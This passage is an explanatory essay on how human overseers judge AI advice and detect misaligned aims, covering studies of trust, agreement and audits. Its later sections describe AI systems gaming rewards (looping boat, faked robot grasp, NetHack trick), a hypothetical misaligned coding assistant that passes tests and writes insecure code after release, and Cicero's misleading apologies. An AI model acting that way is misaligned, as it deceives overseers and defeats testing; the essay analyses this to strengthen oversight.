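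People noticed. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by about 27 points on average when it was wrong, compared with 15 points when it was accurate. They also trusted it less when it was wrong, and the researchers' statistical analysis attributes this entirely to the scores being less in line with what people expected. (Participants reported their surprise and their trust at the same time, so the analysis can't show for certain that one caused the other.)

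Half the participants also saw a chart of how five factors, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too. For example, it might show that an above-average grade had greatly lowered the score. Participants should have been able to spot the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV, but those who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. The charts made them feel that they understood the algorithm better, but did not make its wrong scores any more surprising to them.

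Surprise was a good warning in this experiment because the researchers had made the surprising scores wrong. They did not test cases where the algorithm does better than expected, such as by identifying a good applicant whom the evaluator would have missed. Someone who has learned to treat surprise as a sign of error might turn that applicant down. Even when the scores were accurate, people's ratings were 15 points off on average, so they were already departing from good advice.

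### Explanations written to mislead

The wrong explanations in these experiments were mostly by-products of wrong answers, but someone could also write an explanation specifically to make a wrong answer convincing. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how well this works. They showed 205 people 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and a plausible explanation for it written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7.

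In about two-thirds of cases, people said they had based their rating mainly on the explanation. These ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, the ratings averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

Knowledge therefore seems to protect people, although they may just have been more likely to credit their own knowledge when they knew the answer. They also trusted wrong answers more when the questions were harder. An overseer is in a similar position when a system knows more than they do, because they have to rely on its explanation when they are least able to judge it.

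The experiment measured stated trust, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers. It also used Llama 3.3, and today's best models are much stronger and can probably write more convincing explanations.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can still be useful. The loan staff in Lu's field experiment made better decisions when they could see the algorithm's reasons, because they could notice when the reasons contradicted its recommendation. Most of the explanations that failed were harder to use this way. For example, a chart may show that a student's tuition debt counted heavily towards a prediction of dropping out, but not whether the prediction is right.

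Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × gain from catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a check always reveals an error. A check is then worth up to $2 if the AI is wrong one time in five, but only 10 cents if it is wrong one time in a hundred. People therefore have good reason to check less as a system improves, unless checking also takes less effort or errors do more harm.

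The researchers tested their argument in five maze studies with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker. The routes did not help in 10 by 10 mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves. They did not clearly help in 25 by 25 mazes either, although the researchers had expected them to.

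Later studies supported the same account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. For example, a highlighted line takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right.

A highlighted route is an unusually good explanation because people can use it to check the answer for themselves. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however odd it looked at first. The route therefore helps people recognise surprising but correct choices as well as errors. Similarly, the lung specialists described earlier could look at the spot the AI had marked and often decide for themselves. Few decisions about loans, job applicants or business ideas come with evidence this conclusive and easy to check, though other AI systems may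 be able to do some of the checking.

### Adapting explanations to the person's trust

If explanations mostly persuade, it might help to show them only to people who trust the system too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions and members of the public answering science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

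Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis. When the AI's diagnosis was right but differed from the doctor's own, doctors with low trust rejected it 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. When the diagnosis was wrong, doctors with high trust accepted it 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust.

The researchers then had the AI argue for its answer only when the person's trust was below 5, and give reasons why it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. Among people with low trust, the supporting arguments reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. Among people with high trust, the counterarguments reduced wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23%. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Showing these explanations regardless of trust worked less well, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions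 worse.

Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance. But telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing nothing extra, did not help.

The experiments were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each condition. They also depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would put up with at work. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do so reliably.

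Low trust may also be justified. In the diagnosis task, the AI was right about 71% of the time, while the doctors were right 74% of the time without it, so the doctors' doubts were reasonable even though they rejected too many correct diagnoses. If a system's advice is poor, an explanation that overcomes people's doubts will do harm. Whoever decides when a system should present arguments for its answers therefore needs evidence of how good those answers are, and people's trust in the system doesn't provide it.

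## Can an overseer learn that the AI judges better?

An overseer can learn that an AI judges better than she does if she sees the outcomes of a fair sample of cases. But she often sees no outcomes, or only those of the cases in which she acted. People who see no outcomes tend to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, which favours an AI that shares their mistakes. An overseer who sees only some outcomes may doubt a better AI forever, or become certain that a worse one is better.

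### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Some outcomes aren't known for years, such as the return on a long-term investment. Others are never known because the decision prevents them, as when a college rejects an applicant and can't learn how they would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people decide how much to rely on an AI when they have little or no information about its accuracy.

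As in the later experiment by Ahn's team, participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates before and after seeing an AI's prediction. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, but the majority's answer was wrong in six of them.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 301 people to one of three AIs, which agreed with the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Each was right in 14 of the 20. To lower an AI's agreement without changing its accuracy, the researchers matched every case where it was wrong and most people were right with one where it was right and most people were wrong. Everyone then saw the same predictions for ten more cases, which people in the pilot study had felt unsure about.

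In those ten cases, people relied more on the AI if it had agreed with them more often earlier. When it contradicted their first answer, those who had seen the most agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. This tendency appeared whether the AI was right or wrong.

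The researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy, and participants couldn't have known that. In ordinary life, agreement may be a useful clue to accuracy, and people have few others. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment in which people received AI recommendations without feedback, found no sign that participants as a group learned over time.

Agreement on the decision seems to matter particularly when people choose an adviser for new tasks. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants making this choice shifted towards AI advisers that had recommended decisions in line with their values, and away from one whose stated reasons matched their values but whose recommendations did not.

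### What agreement can show

Suppose an overseer and an AI make the same yes-or-no decisions. The AI is right with probability *a* and the overseer with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

| | Agreement if the overseer is right 70% of the time | Agreement if the overseer is right 40% of the time |
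|---|---|---|
| AI that is right 90% of the time | 66% | 42% |
| AI that is right 70% of the time | 58% | 46% |
| AI that copies the overseer's answers, errors included | 100% | 100% |

The overseer who is right 70% of the time agrees more often with the more accurate of the two independent AIs, but a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy produces a difference of only 8 points in agreement. Over 100 cases, chance often moves the agreement rate by 5 points, so she would need several hundred cases to tell the two AIs apart reliably.

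The AI that copies the overseer is more dangerous than the more accurate one that contradicts her. It always agrees with her but, like her, is right only 70% of the time. The AI that is right 90% of the time contradicts her in a third of cases, and even an infallible AI would contradict her in 30%.

The better of the two independent AIs agrees less often with an overseer who is right 40% of the time. Few people do worse than a coin toss across a whole job, but they can easily do so on misleading cases, such as the kitchen game after the chef left. An AI's correct choices are also most likely to surprise people in those cases.

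The reversal is less of a problem when there are more options, because an overseer and an AI that are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. With five options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the overseer who is right 40% of the time would agree with the better AI in 37.5% of cases and with the worse one in 32.5%. Agreement then rises with the AI's accuracy as long as the overseer does better than guessing.

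To get from agreement to accuracy, an overseer also has to know how good she is. For yes-or-no decisions, rearranging the formula gives:

*a* = (agreement rate + *h* − 1) ÷ (2*h* − 1)

If she sees 66% agreement and knows that she is right 70% of the time, she can work out that the AI is right 90% of the time. If she wrongly believes that she is right 90% of the time, she will infer from the same 66% that the AI is right only 70% of the time. She will then think she is the better judge by 20 points, when the AI is better by that amount.

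Even if the overseer knows nothing about her own accuracy or how her errors overlap with the AI's, their rate of disagreement limits how much better the AI can be. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the rate at which they disagree. An AI that agrees with her 95% of the time is at most five percentage points more accurate than she is. If she picks the AI that agrees with her most, she therefore picks one that can be only slightly more accurate than she is.

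Agreement with the overseer is a good guide to the AI's accuracy when she is nearly always right about the cases she compares, the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, and the AI is about as good on those cases as on the rest. Suppose she compares answers only where she feels confident, and is right in 95% of those cases. An AI that is right 90% of the time would agree with her in 86% of them, while one that is right 70% of the time would agree in 68%. This 18-point gap is a reason to give more weight to agreement on confident answers, if that confidence is justified.

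Lu and Yin warn that overconfident people will underrate a good AI, and that people who share an AI's biases will overrate it. An AI trained to imitate human judgements is especially likely to share its overseer's errors.

### Does agreement still matter once people know more?

Lu and Yin's second experiment, with 466 people, used AIs that were right in either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases and agreed with the majority in either 50% or 80% of them. After those cases, participants learned the AI's overall accuracy. Accuracy then clearly affected how much they relied on the AI, but earlier agreement did not.

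When the AI turned out to be right 80% of the time, people who had disagreed with it more seemed to rely on it slightly more, though this could be chance. The researchers suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves, which would be reasonable. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and you disagree with it in half of all cases, you are right in at most 70%. If you disagree with it in only 20%, you could be right every time.

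A single accuracy figure can therefore correct much of the harm done by judging an AI by how often the overseer agrees with it. But an AI that gets 16 of 20 cases right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%, so an overseer who treats the 80% as exact would give it too much weight.

The third experiment again gave people no information about accuracy. The researchers tried to keep agreement roughly constant and varied how confident people were likely to be in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Confident disagreements reduced reliance when people had also been confident in the cases where they agreed, but made no clear difference when people had agreed mainly on cases they felt unsure about. Someone who feels unsure about the task may therefore ignore a disagreement that should worry them. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments,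 because actual agreement differed between the groups and the researchers had to restrict their analysis to 308 of the 402 participants to make it comparable.

A later study, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), found weaker effects of agreement. In it, 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers switched between two real algorithms with almost the same accuracy, so that the predictions shown agreed with the participant's own on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Half the conditions included feedback on whether each defendant had been rearrested.

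When people got no feedback, there was some evidence that those who saw five agreements relied on the algorithm more than those who saw one, mainly in difficult cases. Seeing nine did not significantly increase reliance further. When people got feedback, agreement had no detectable effect. Feedback reduced reliance overall, whereas it increased reliance in Ahn's experiment. This difference may be because the algorithms here were right only about two-thirds of the time.

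Two differences between the studies could explain the weaker result. Fogliato's participants knew that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, so they had less need to judge it by how often it agreed with them. The algorithm's agreement with them also varied on hard cases, whereas in Lu and Yin's first experiment it varied on cases people felt sure about. Fogliato's participants were right in only 45% of the hard cases, so if their errors were independent of the algorithm's, more agreement on those cases would have been slight evidence that the algorithm was worse.

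Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions. Without feedback, those who saw the AI agree with them five times rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who saw it agree once. So an AI that makes the same errors as an overseer could make her more confident in them, even if she doesn't rely on it more.

### When overruling hides the evidence

Many overseers do see outcomes, but their own decisions determine which ones. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient has cancer. If she doesn't order it, she may never know whether the AI that recommended it was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled mathematically what such an overseer would come to believe.

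In their model, a case either needs action or doesn't, and the overseer knows what share of cases need it. The AI is one of two types, better than her or worse. She knows how accurate each type is but not which type she has. For each case:

1. The overseer forms her own view on whether to act, and the AI gives its recommendation. I call a recommendation to act an alarm.
2. She combines the two, giving the AI's recommendation more weight the more strongly she believes that it is the better type. She acts if the probability that the case needs action reaches a cutoff, which depends on the costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act.
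3. If she acts, she learns whether action was needed, and so whether the AI was right. She then updates her belief.
4. If she doesn't act, she learns nothing and her belief stays where it was.

In step 3, she uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that the AI is the better type:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this recommendation from the better type ÷ chance of it from the worse type)

Both chances depend on whether the case turned out to need action.

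When the overseer and the AI agree, she does what both suggest. When they disagree, her choice depends on how strongly she believes that the AI judges better. Above one threshold of belief, an alarm is enough to make her act against her own view. Above a second threshold, the absence of an alarm is enough to stop her acting when she otherwise would. The AI in effect decides if her belief is above both thresholds, and she decides if it is below both. If her belief is above only the first, she acts when either she or the AI favours acting. If it is above only the second, she acts only when both do.

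### A worked example

Suppose the better AI is right in 90% of cases that need action (its sensitivity) and in 90% of those that don't (its specificity). Both figures are 70% for the worse AI and 80% for the overseer. Assume that her cutoff for acting equals the share of cases that need action. Both thresholds are then 50%, so she follows the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely to be the better AI than the worse one.

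Say that 20 cases in every 100 need action. On average, the two types would then produce:

| Per 100 cases | Better AI | Worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 8 | 24 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 6 |
| Cases correctly left alone | 72 | 56 |

While the overseer follows the AI, she acts only on alarms, so she sees the outcomes in the top two rows but not the bottom two. Her odds that the AI is better rise by a factor of about 1.29 (0.9 ÷ 0.7) after each correct alarm and fall to one third of their previous value (0.1 ÷ 0.3) after each false one. More than four correct alarms are therefore needed to offset one false alarm, but even the better AI gives only 18 correct alarms for every 8 false ones. As a result, her belief in it tends to fall while she follows it.

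If she starts out 60% sure that the AI is better, one false alarm reduces this to 33%, and she goes back to her own judgement. She now acts on some cases in which the AI gave no alarm, so she sees some of its correct decisions to leave a case alone. The better AI is right in 90% of the cases she checks this way, and three correct recommendations in a row bring her belief back up to 52%. She then starts following it again, sees only its alarms, and soon loses confidence, in a cycle that can repeat forever.

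De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that whether this happens depends on how often action is needed. For the better AI, the critical share *p* is the one at which correct and false alarms exactly balance in their effect on her belief:

*p* × 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) = (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.33. For the worse AI, replacing the multipliers 0.9 and 0.1 outside the logarithms with 0.7 and 0.3 gives *p* ≈ 0.65. In the long run:

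| Share of cases that need action | If the AI is better | If the AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | She doubts it forever | She learns that it is worse |
| 33% to 65% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| Above 65% | She learns that it is better | She may learn that it is worse, or become certain that it is better |

The last entry is the more dangerous failure. Suppose 80 cases in 100 need action and she follows the worse AI. It gives 56 correct alarms and 6 false ones, so it is right in 90% of the cases whose outcomes she sees, and she never finds out about the 24 it missed. If she starts out 60% sure that it is better, she has a more than one in three chance of following it forever. She would then make 30 mistakes per 100 cases, compared with 20 if she had ignored it.

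The critical shares depend only on how accurate the two types of AI are, so they would be the same for a more skilled overseer. Changing her cutoff would move the thresholds at which she switches between her own judgement and the AI's, but not the critical shares. This holds as long as she would side with an AI she knew to be better and against one she knew to be worse.

These results offer another explanation for the frequent overrides described earlier. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out that people may systematically overrule an algorithm because their working conditions prevent them from learning how good it is, even if they have no inherent distrust of machines.

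Distrust can also stop an overseer from learning that the AI judges better. De Véricourt and Gurkan consider an overseer who gives the AI's errors extra weight, much as Dietvorst's participants seemed to. When 40% of cases need action, an unbiased overseer would recognise an AI that judges better than she does. But an overseer who counts each of its errors as more than about 1.4 errors will doubt it forever, and one who counts each as more than about 2.1 will eventually become certain that it is worse. The same bias can also protect her from an AI that judges worse than she does. When 80% of cases need action, counting each error as more than about 2.1 errors ensures that she won't end up trusting such an AI.

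### What the modelled overseer ignores

The overseer in this model learns nothing from cases in which she doesn't act, although a fully rational overseer would. When 20% of cases need action, the better AI gives no alarm in 74 cases out of 100, and the worse AI gives none in 62. Each case without an alarm is therefore slight evidence that she has the better AI, and should multiply the odds that she does by 74 ÷ 62, or about 1.19.

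That is easy to overlook in a single case, but it adds up. Over 100 typical cases with the better AI, the alarms alone would reduce the odds that the AI is the better type by a factor of about 70, while the 74 cases without an alarm would multiply them by nearly 500,000. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that an overseer who uses all this information always learns which type she has. By their formula, she would recognise the better AI in this example even if she gave the unverified cases without an alarm only about a third of their proper weight.

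To use this information, an overseer needs to know how common the condition is. If a hospital's AI gives few alarms, the AI may be good, or the hospital may have fewer sick patients than usual. An overseer who is unsure how common the condition is can learn much less from the absence of alarms.

Real people probably don't ignore unverified cases completely, either. Lu and Yin's participants changed how much they relied on an AI without seeing any outcomes, apparently because they treated their own confident answers as correct. An overseer who did that would count an alarm she had confidently overruled as a mistake by the AI. This would further lower her opinion of an AI that judges better than she does, so real overseers could do worse than the modelled one. The theorems show how learning can fail but don't establish how often it does.

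An overseer who cares about future cases would also consider what she will learn from each decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that knows more than its overseer about the quality of its proposals, and their choices influence their shared beliefs from round to round. Acting on a doubtful alarm may then be worthwhile partly because of what she learns from it. The overseer in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model considers only the current case, which is understandable when a patient's health is at stake.

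### Running the AI in parallel

One remedy is a trial period in which the AI makes recommendations that don't affect any decisions. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that an overseer who makes every decision herself, and compares the AI's recommendations with the outcomes she sees, will eventually learn whether it judges better than she does. She still sees outcomes only when she acts, but the AI no longer influences when she acts. She therefore sees outcomes for some cases the AI flagged and some it didn't, including both problems it missed and cases it correctly left alone.

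In the example where 20% of cases need action, she would need very roughly 40 verified cases to go from 50% to 99% confident that she has the better AI. She acts on about a third of cases, so the trial would need about 125 in total. During the trial she would make about a dozen more mistakes than if she had followed the AI from the start. That is a small number if she will use the AI for thousands of cases, but she may have to repeat the trial whenever the developer releases a substantially different version.

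When outcomes are unavailable, a second person's opinion can provide some evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a system where a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. If both people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are independent, the final decision is right 87% of the time, which is much better than one person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

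The second person's votes are also evidence of the AI's accuracy. Under the same assumptions, that person would side with the AI in 62% of disagreements, compared with 50% if the AI were no more accurate than the people. But people's errors are often far from independent. In the first 20 cases of Lu and Yin's first experiment, at least 80% of people in the pilot study had given the same answer, even where it was wrong, so a second person would usually have repeated the first one's mistake.

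A trial can also miss the AI's advantage if the overseer learns only about cases in which she acts. The AI might be no better than she is at judging those cases but much better at spotting the ones she wrongly dismisses. Somebody has to check the cases she dismissed to find that out.

### Auditing overrides and cases left alone

Suppose again that 20% of cases need action, and that the overseer is using her own judgement. In 1,000 cases, she would overrule about 100 alarms from the better AI, of which 36 would be correct, or 220 from the worse AI, of which 28 would be correct. An audit of 25 randomly chosen overrides would find about nine correct alarms if the AI is the better type and about three if it is the worse type. If she had thought the two types equally likely, finding nine should make her about 99% sure that the AI is the better type.

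Most of the alarms she overruled were false in both cases, so that doesn't show she is the better judge. Whether she should have overruled them depends on the cutoff for acting, which is 20% in this example. With the better AI, 36% of the alarms she overruled were correct, so she should have acted on them. With the worse AI, only 13% were correct, so she was right to overrule them.

Hospitals can sometimes check overrides without treating anyone differently, as with the Johns Hopkins sepsis records described earlier. If they can't check every override, they should audit a random sample. Auditors who look only at overrides that seem doubtful will mostly miss those where the overseer was confident and wrong. They can check some kinds of case more often than others, as long as every case has some chance of selection and they correct for the different sampling rates. If they check one override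 in 20 at random and find 18 in which the alarm was correct, they can estimate that there were about 360 in all.

No such correction works for cases that nobody would ever check. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) explains why records give a biased estimate of a policy's performance when the policy includes actions that people never took in some kinds of case. It proposes using cases in which human experts decide consistently, and assuming that an action they never choose would have been a poor one. This may be reasonable where the experts are reliable, but it would misclassify the surprising, correct choices that an overseer most needs to learn about.

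Auditing overrides is not enough, because the failures in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model arise while the overseer is following the AI. During that time, she needs to see how the cases without an alarm turned out. In the worked example, if she still ignored every unverified case, she would have to check about 27% of the cases without an alarm to keep her belief in the better AI from tending to fall. She would have to check about 33% to keep her belief in the worse AI from tending to rise when 80% of cases need action. She could check far fewer if she used them to estimate the AI's overall error rate, counting each checked case as ten if she checked one in ten.

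Such checks can be expensive. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays, but it would lose money on some of them. A doctor can't order biopsies at random just to test an AI, though she may be able to follow up with patients later. An audit also needs a real outcome, or a judge who is clearly better than the overseer. An auditor with only the same training and information as the overseer may just measure agreement again. Even an AI with a very good record could have a wrong aim that the audited cases gave it no reason to pursue.

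Counting overrides instead would be much cheaper, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. It recommends recording the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases. Recorded reasons would make a random audit more useful, because a hospital could compare overrides based on a fact the AI lacked, such as the dialysis patient's catheter, with overrides based only on a feeling that the recommendation looked odd. If the audit found that the first kind usually helped and the second usually did harm, the hospital could discourage only the second.

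## What does a surprising action reveal about an AI's aims?

A surprising action on its own usually reveals little about an AI's aims, because the system may have reasoned better than its overseer, made an ordinary mistake, or pursued an aim that nobody meant it to have. How suspicious the overseer should become depends on how often a system with the right aim would also surprise her. A capable system with a wrong aim may also avoid actions that look odd.

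### Three explanations for a surprise

Suppose an AI that manages inventory for a shop orders ten times as many umbrellas as usual. The order alone doesn't show why the AI placed it. The AI may have seen signs of a wet month that the staff missed, or it may have put a decimal point in the wrong place. The owner may also have rewarded it for never running out of anything, which would give it a reason to order more umbrellas than the shop can sell.

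The right response depends on the explanation. If the AI reasoned well, the owner should let the order go through. If it made a mistake, she should cancel the order and fix the cause, but she can keep using the system. If it has a wrong aim, cancelling one order isn't enough, because the same aim affects its other decisions, including those that look normal.

The explanations can overlap because a system can reason well or badly whatever its aim. Specification gaming often takes good reasoning, and a system with a wrong aim also makes mistakes. From here on, a system is misaligned if it pursues an aim its overseers did not intend, and aligned if it doesn't.

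A system can have the wrong aim because someone rewarded the wrong thing, as the shop owner did, or because it learned something other than what its training rewarded. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that engineers need to trace a failure to its source before blaming the objective. They add that an unexpected action does not prove that a system has acquired a different objective, just as a high score does not prove that it did the intended task.

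### Brilliant strategies and gamed scores

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. Some resemble AlphaGo's move 37, and others are cases of specification gaming. The anecdotes show how similar the two can look, but they can't show how common either is, because people remember and retell the most striking cases.

Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017, made bets that looked like blunders. With $100 in the pot, a person might bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Noam Brown, who led its development, says that many top players had ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. But a well-used overbet puts opponents in a very difficult position. Someone holding the second-best possible hand might spend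 five minutes wondering whether Libratus was bluffing. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

Some agents trained on the computer game StarCraft II also seemed to play badly. The researchers rewarded them for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. They earned more reward by prolonging the fight than by winning it, but a spectator might have suspected a blunder or a subtle plan to wear the enemy down.

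Diplodocus, a program built by Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players control European powers and cannot talk to each other. While playing England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners also abandoned something people thought essential, the race itself. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared, while repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average it scored 20% more than human players.

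All four systems did something that looked foolish and did well on the measure their developers had given them. Libratus and Diplodocus were winning, which was what their developers wanted. The StarCraft and CoastRunners agents were earning points that their developers had used as a substitute for winning. To tell these cases apart, an overseer has to know what the developers wanted and check whether the system achieved it. Both are easy when a boat never finishes the race, but much harder with a company's ten-year investment plan.

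A surprisingly good result needs the same check. In one experiment, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in NetHack, a dungeon game. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent scored a success 40% of the time. When the researchers looked at how it had played, they found that it had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made other monsters keep changing their appearance, and the scoring program counted a success when one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it was better at exploring. A more capable agent can therefore find more ingenious ways to cheat as well as play better.

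A wrong aim sometimes causes no surprise. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people watch video clips and pick the better attempt. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. In a StarCraft experiment, the agents' rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going to plan. The agents had learned to leave the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them. An overseer who investigates only what looks odd would miss cases like these.

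### How much should one surprise change the odds?

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 (2%) are misaligned. Each takes one action. Suppose a misaligned system surprises its overseer 30% of the time and an aligned one 5% of the time, whether through good reasoning or by mistake. On average, 6 of the misaligned systems and 49 of the aligned ones will do something surprising. If an overseer knows only that her system is one of those 55, the probability that it is misaligned is 6 ÷ 55, or about 11%.

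The odds form of Bayes' rule used earlier gives the same answer. A surprise is six times as likely from a misaligned system as from an aligned one, and multiplying the odds of misalignment by this ratio raises them from 2:98 to 12:98. If both kinds of system were equally likely to surprise her, the ratio would be 1 and the surprise would not change the odds. The table shows how the result changes with the two rates.

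| | Surprises from 20 misaligned systems | Surprises from 980 aligned systems | Chance that a surprising system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems rarely surprise (5%), misaligned ones often do (30%) | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| Both often surprise (30%) | 6 | 294 | 2% |
| Aligned systems often surprise (30%), misaligned ones rarely do (5%) | 1 | 294 | 0.3% |

In the second row, aligned systems are much better than their overseers and so make many correct choices the overseers didn't expect. A surprise is then no reason for suspicion. In the third row, misaligned systems avoid attracting attention, so a surprise counts slightly in a system's favour.

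Even in the first row, a surprising system is probably aligned, but an 11% risk that it isn't can be enough to justify blocking its action. Suppose that surprising actions are always harmful if they come from misaligned systems and always correct if they come from aligned ones. The action then has an 89% chance of being correct in the first row and a 98% chance in the second. Suppose also that accepting a harmful action would do nine times as much harm as accepting a correct one would do good. Under the rule given earlier for decisions that can't wait, the threshold for accepting an action is then 90%, so an overseer should block the action in the first row and accept it in the second.

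As an aligned system improves, it will surprise people more often on tasks they do badly. On tasks they already do almost perfectly, such as adding up invoices, it will surprise them less often because it makes fewer mistakes. A surprise on one of these tasks is more suspicious from a normally reliable system than from one that often makes mistakes.

With the rates in the first row, a second surprise would raise the probability of misalignment from 11% to 42%, and a third would raise it to 82%. This assumes that the surprises are independent, which they often aren't. A poker player who saw Libratus make three enormous bets, for example, learned only one surprising thing about it. About six unsurprising actions would cancel out one surprise, so this is a weak test of any system that can behave normally when it needs to.

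In practice, nobody knows how often aligned systems surprise their overseers, or how often misaligned ones do. An overseer can estimate how often systems surprise her overall, but to work out the rate for aligned systems she would already have to know which ones are aligned. Much of the disagreement about odd AI behaviour is about the ratio of these two rates. People who think an aligned system would often have done the same thing will be less alarmed by an incident than people who think it hardly ever would.

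A more specific description of a surprising action can help overseers judge whether a system is misaligned. Almost any system sometimes does something odd, but fewer do something odd that reduces people's ability to monitor them. If a misaligned system does this 3% of the time and an aligned one 0.1% of the time, the misaligned system is 30 times as likely to do it, and seeing it once would raise the probability of misalignment from 2% to 38%. Overseers should therefore pay more attention to what an unexpected action achieves than to how unexpected it is.

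### When a misaligned system avoids attention

The third row of the table, which may seem far-fetched, requires a misaligned system to behave as if it knew what would make people suspicious. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that developers should plan for this. They imagine a company that thinks there is a 50% chance its new coding assistant is misaligned. The company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and will release it only if it never writes insecure code.

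If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the situation, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. So if the company's assistant passed them all, the chance that it was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that could recognise the tests might write secure code during them and insecure code afterwards. Passing would then be no evidence of alignment, and the company should still think the chance of misalignment was 50%.

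Suppose instead that the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, and gains from insecure code only after release. Its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in every 1,000 tasks. It would then have a 37% chance of passing every test, so a company that saw it pass should reduce its estimate of the risk from 50% to about 27%. The tests still help, but much less than in the simple calculation. If the company released the misaligned assistant and used it 10,000 times, it would get about ten pieces of insecure code.

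These models are deliberately simple and assume that testers recognise every piece of insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that testers may overlook harm or blame it on something else, and that a misaligned system might favour misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake. An overseer who finds a plausible mistake behind a surprising action therefore hasn't completely ruled out a wrong aim.

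Meta's program Cicero shows how easily people accept an AI's excuse for its behaviour. Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its messages had to match its plans, and a filter blocked any that would harm its position, so it sometimes sent nothing to an ally it was about to annoy. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, it would often begin the next round of talks by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. The ally would often forgive this as an understandable mistake and keep cooperating. Zijlstra thinks Cicero wrote these apologies because people in its training data often say such things after a silence.

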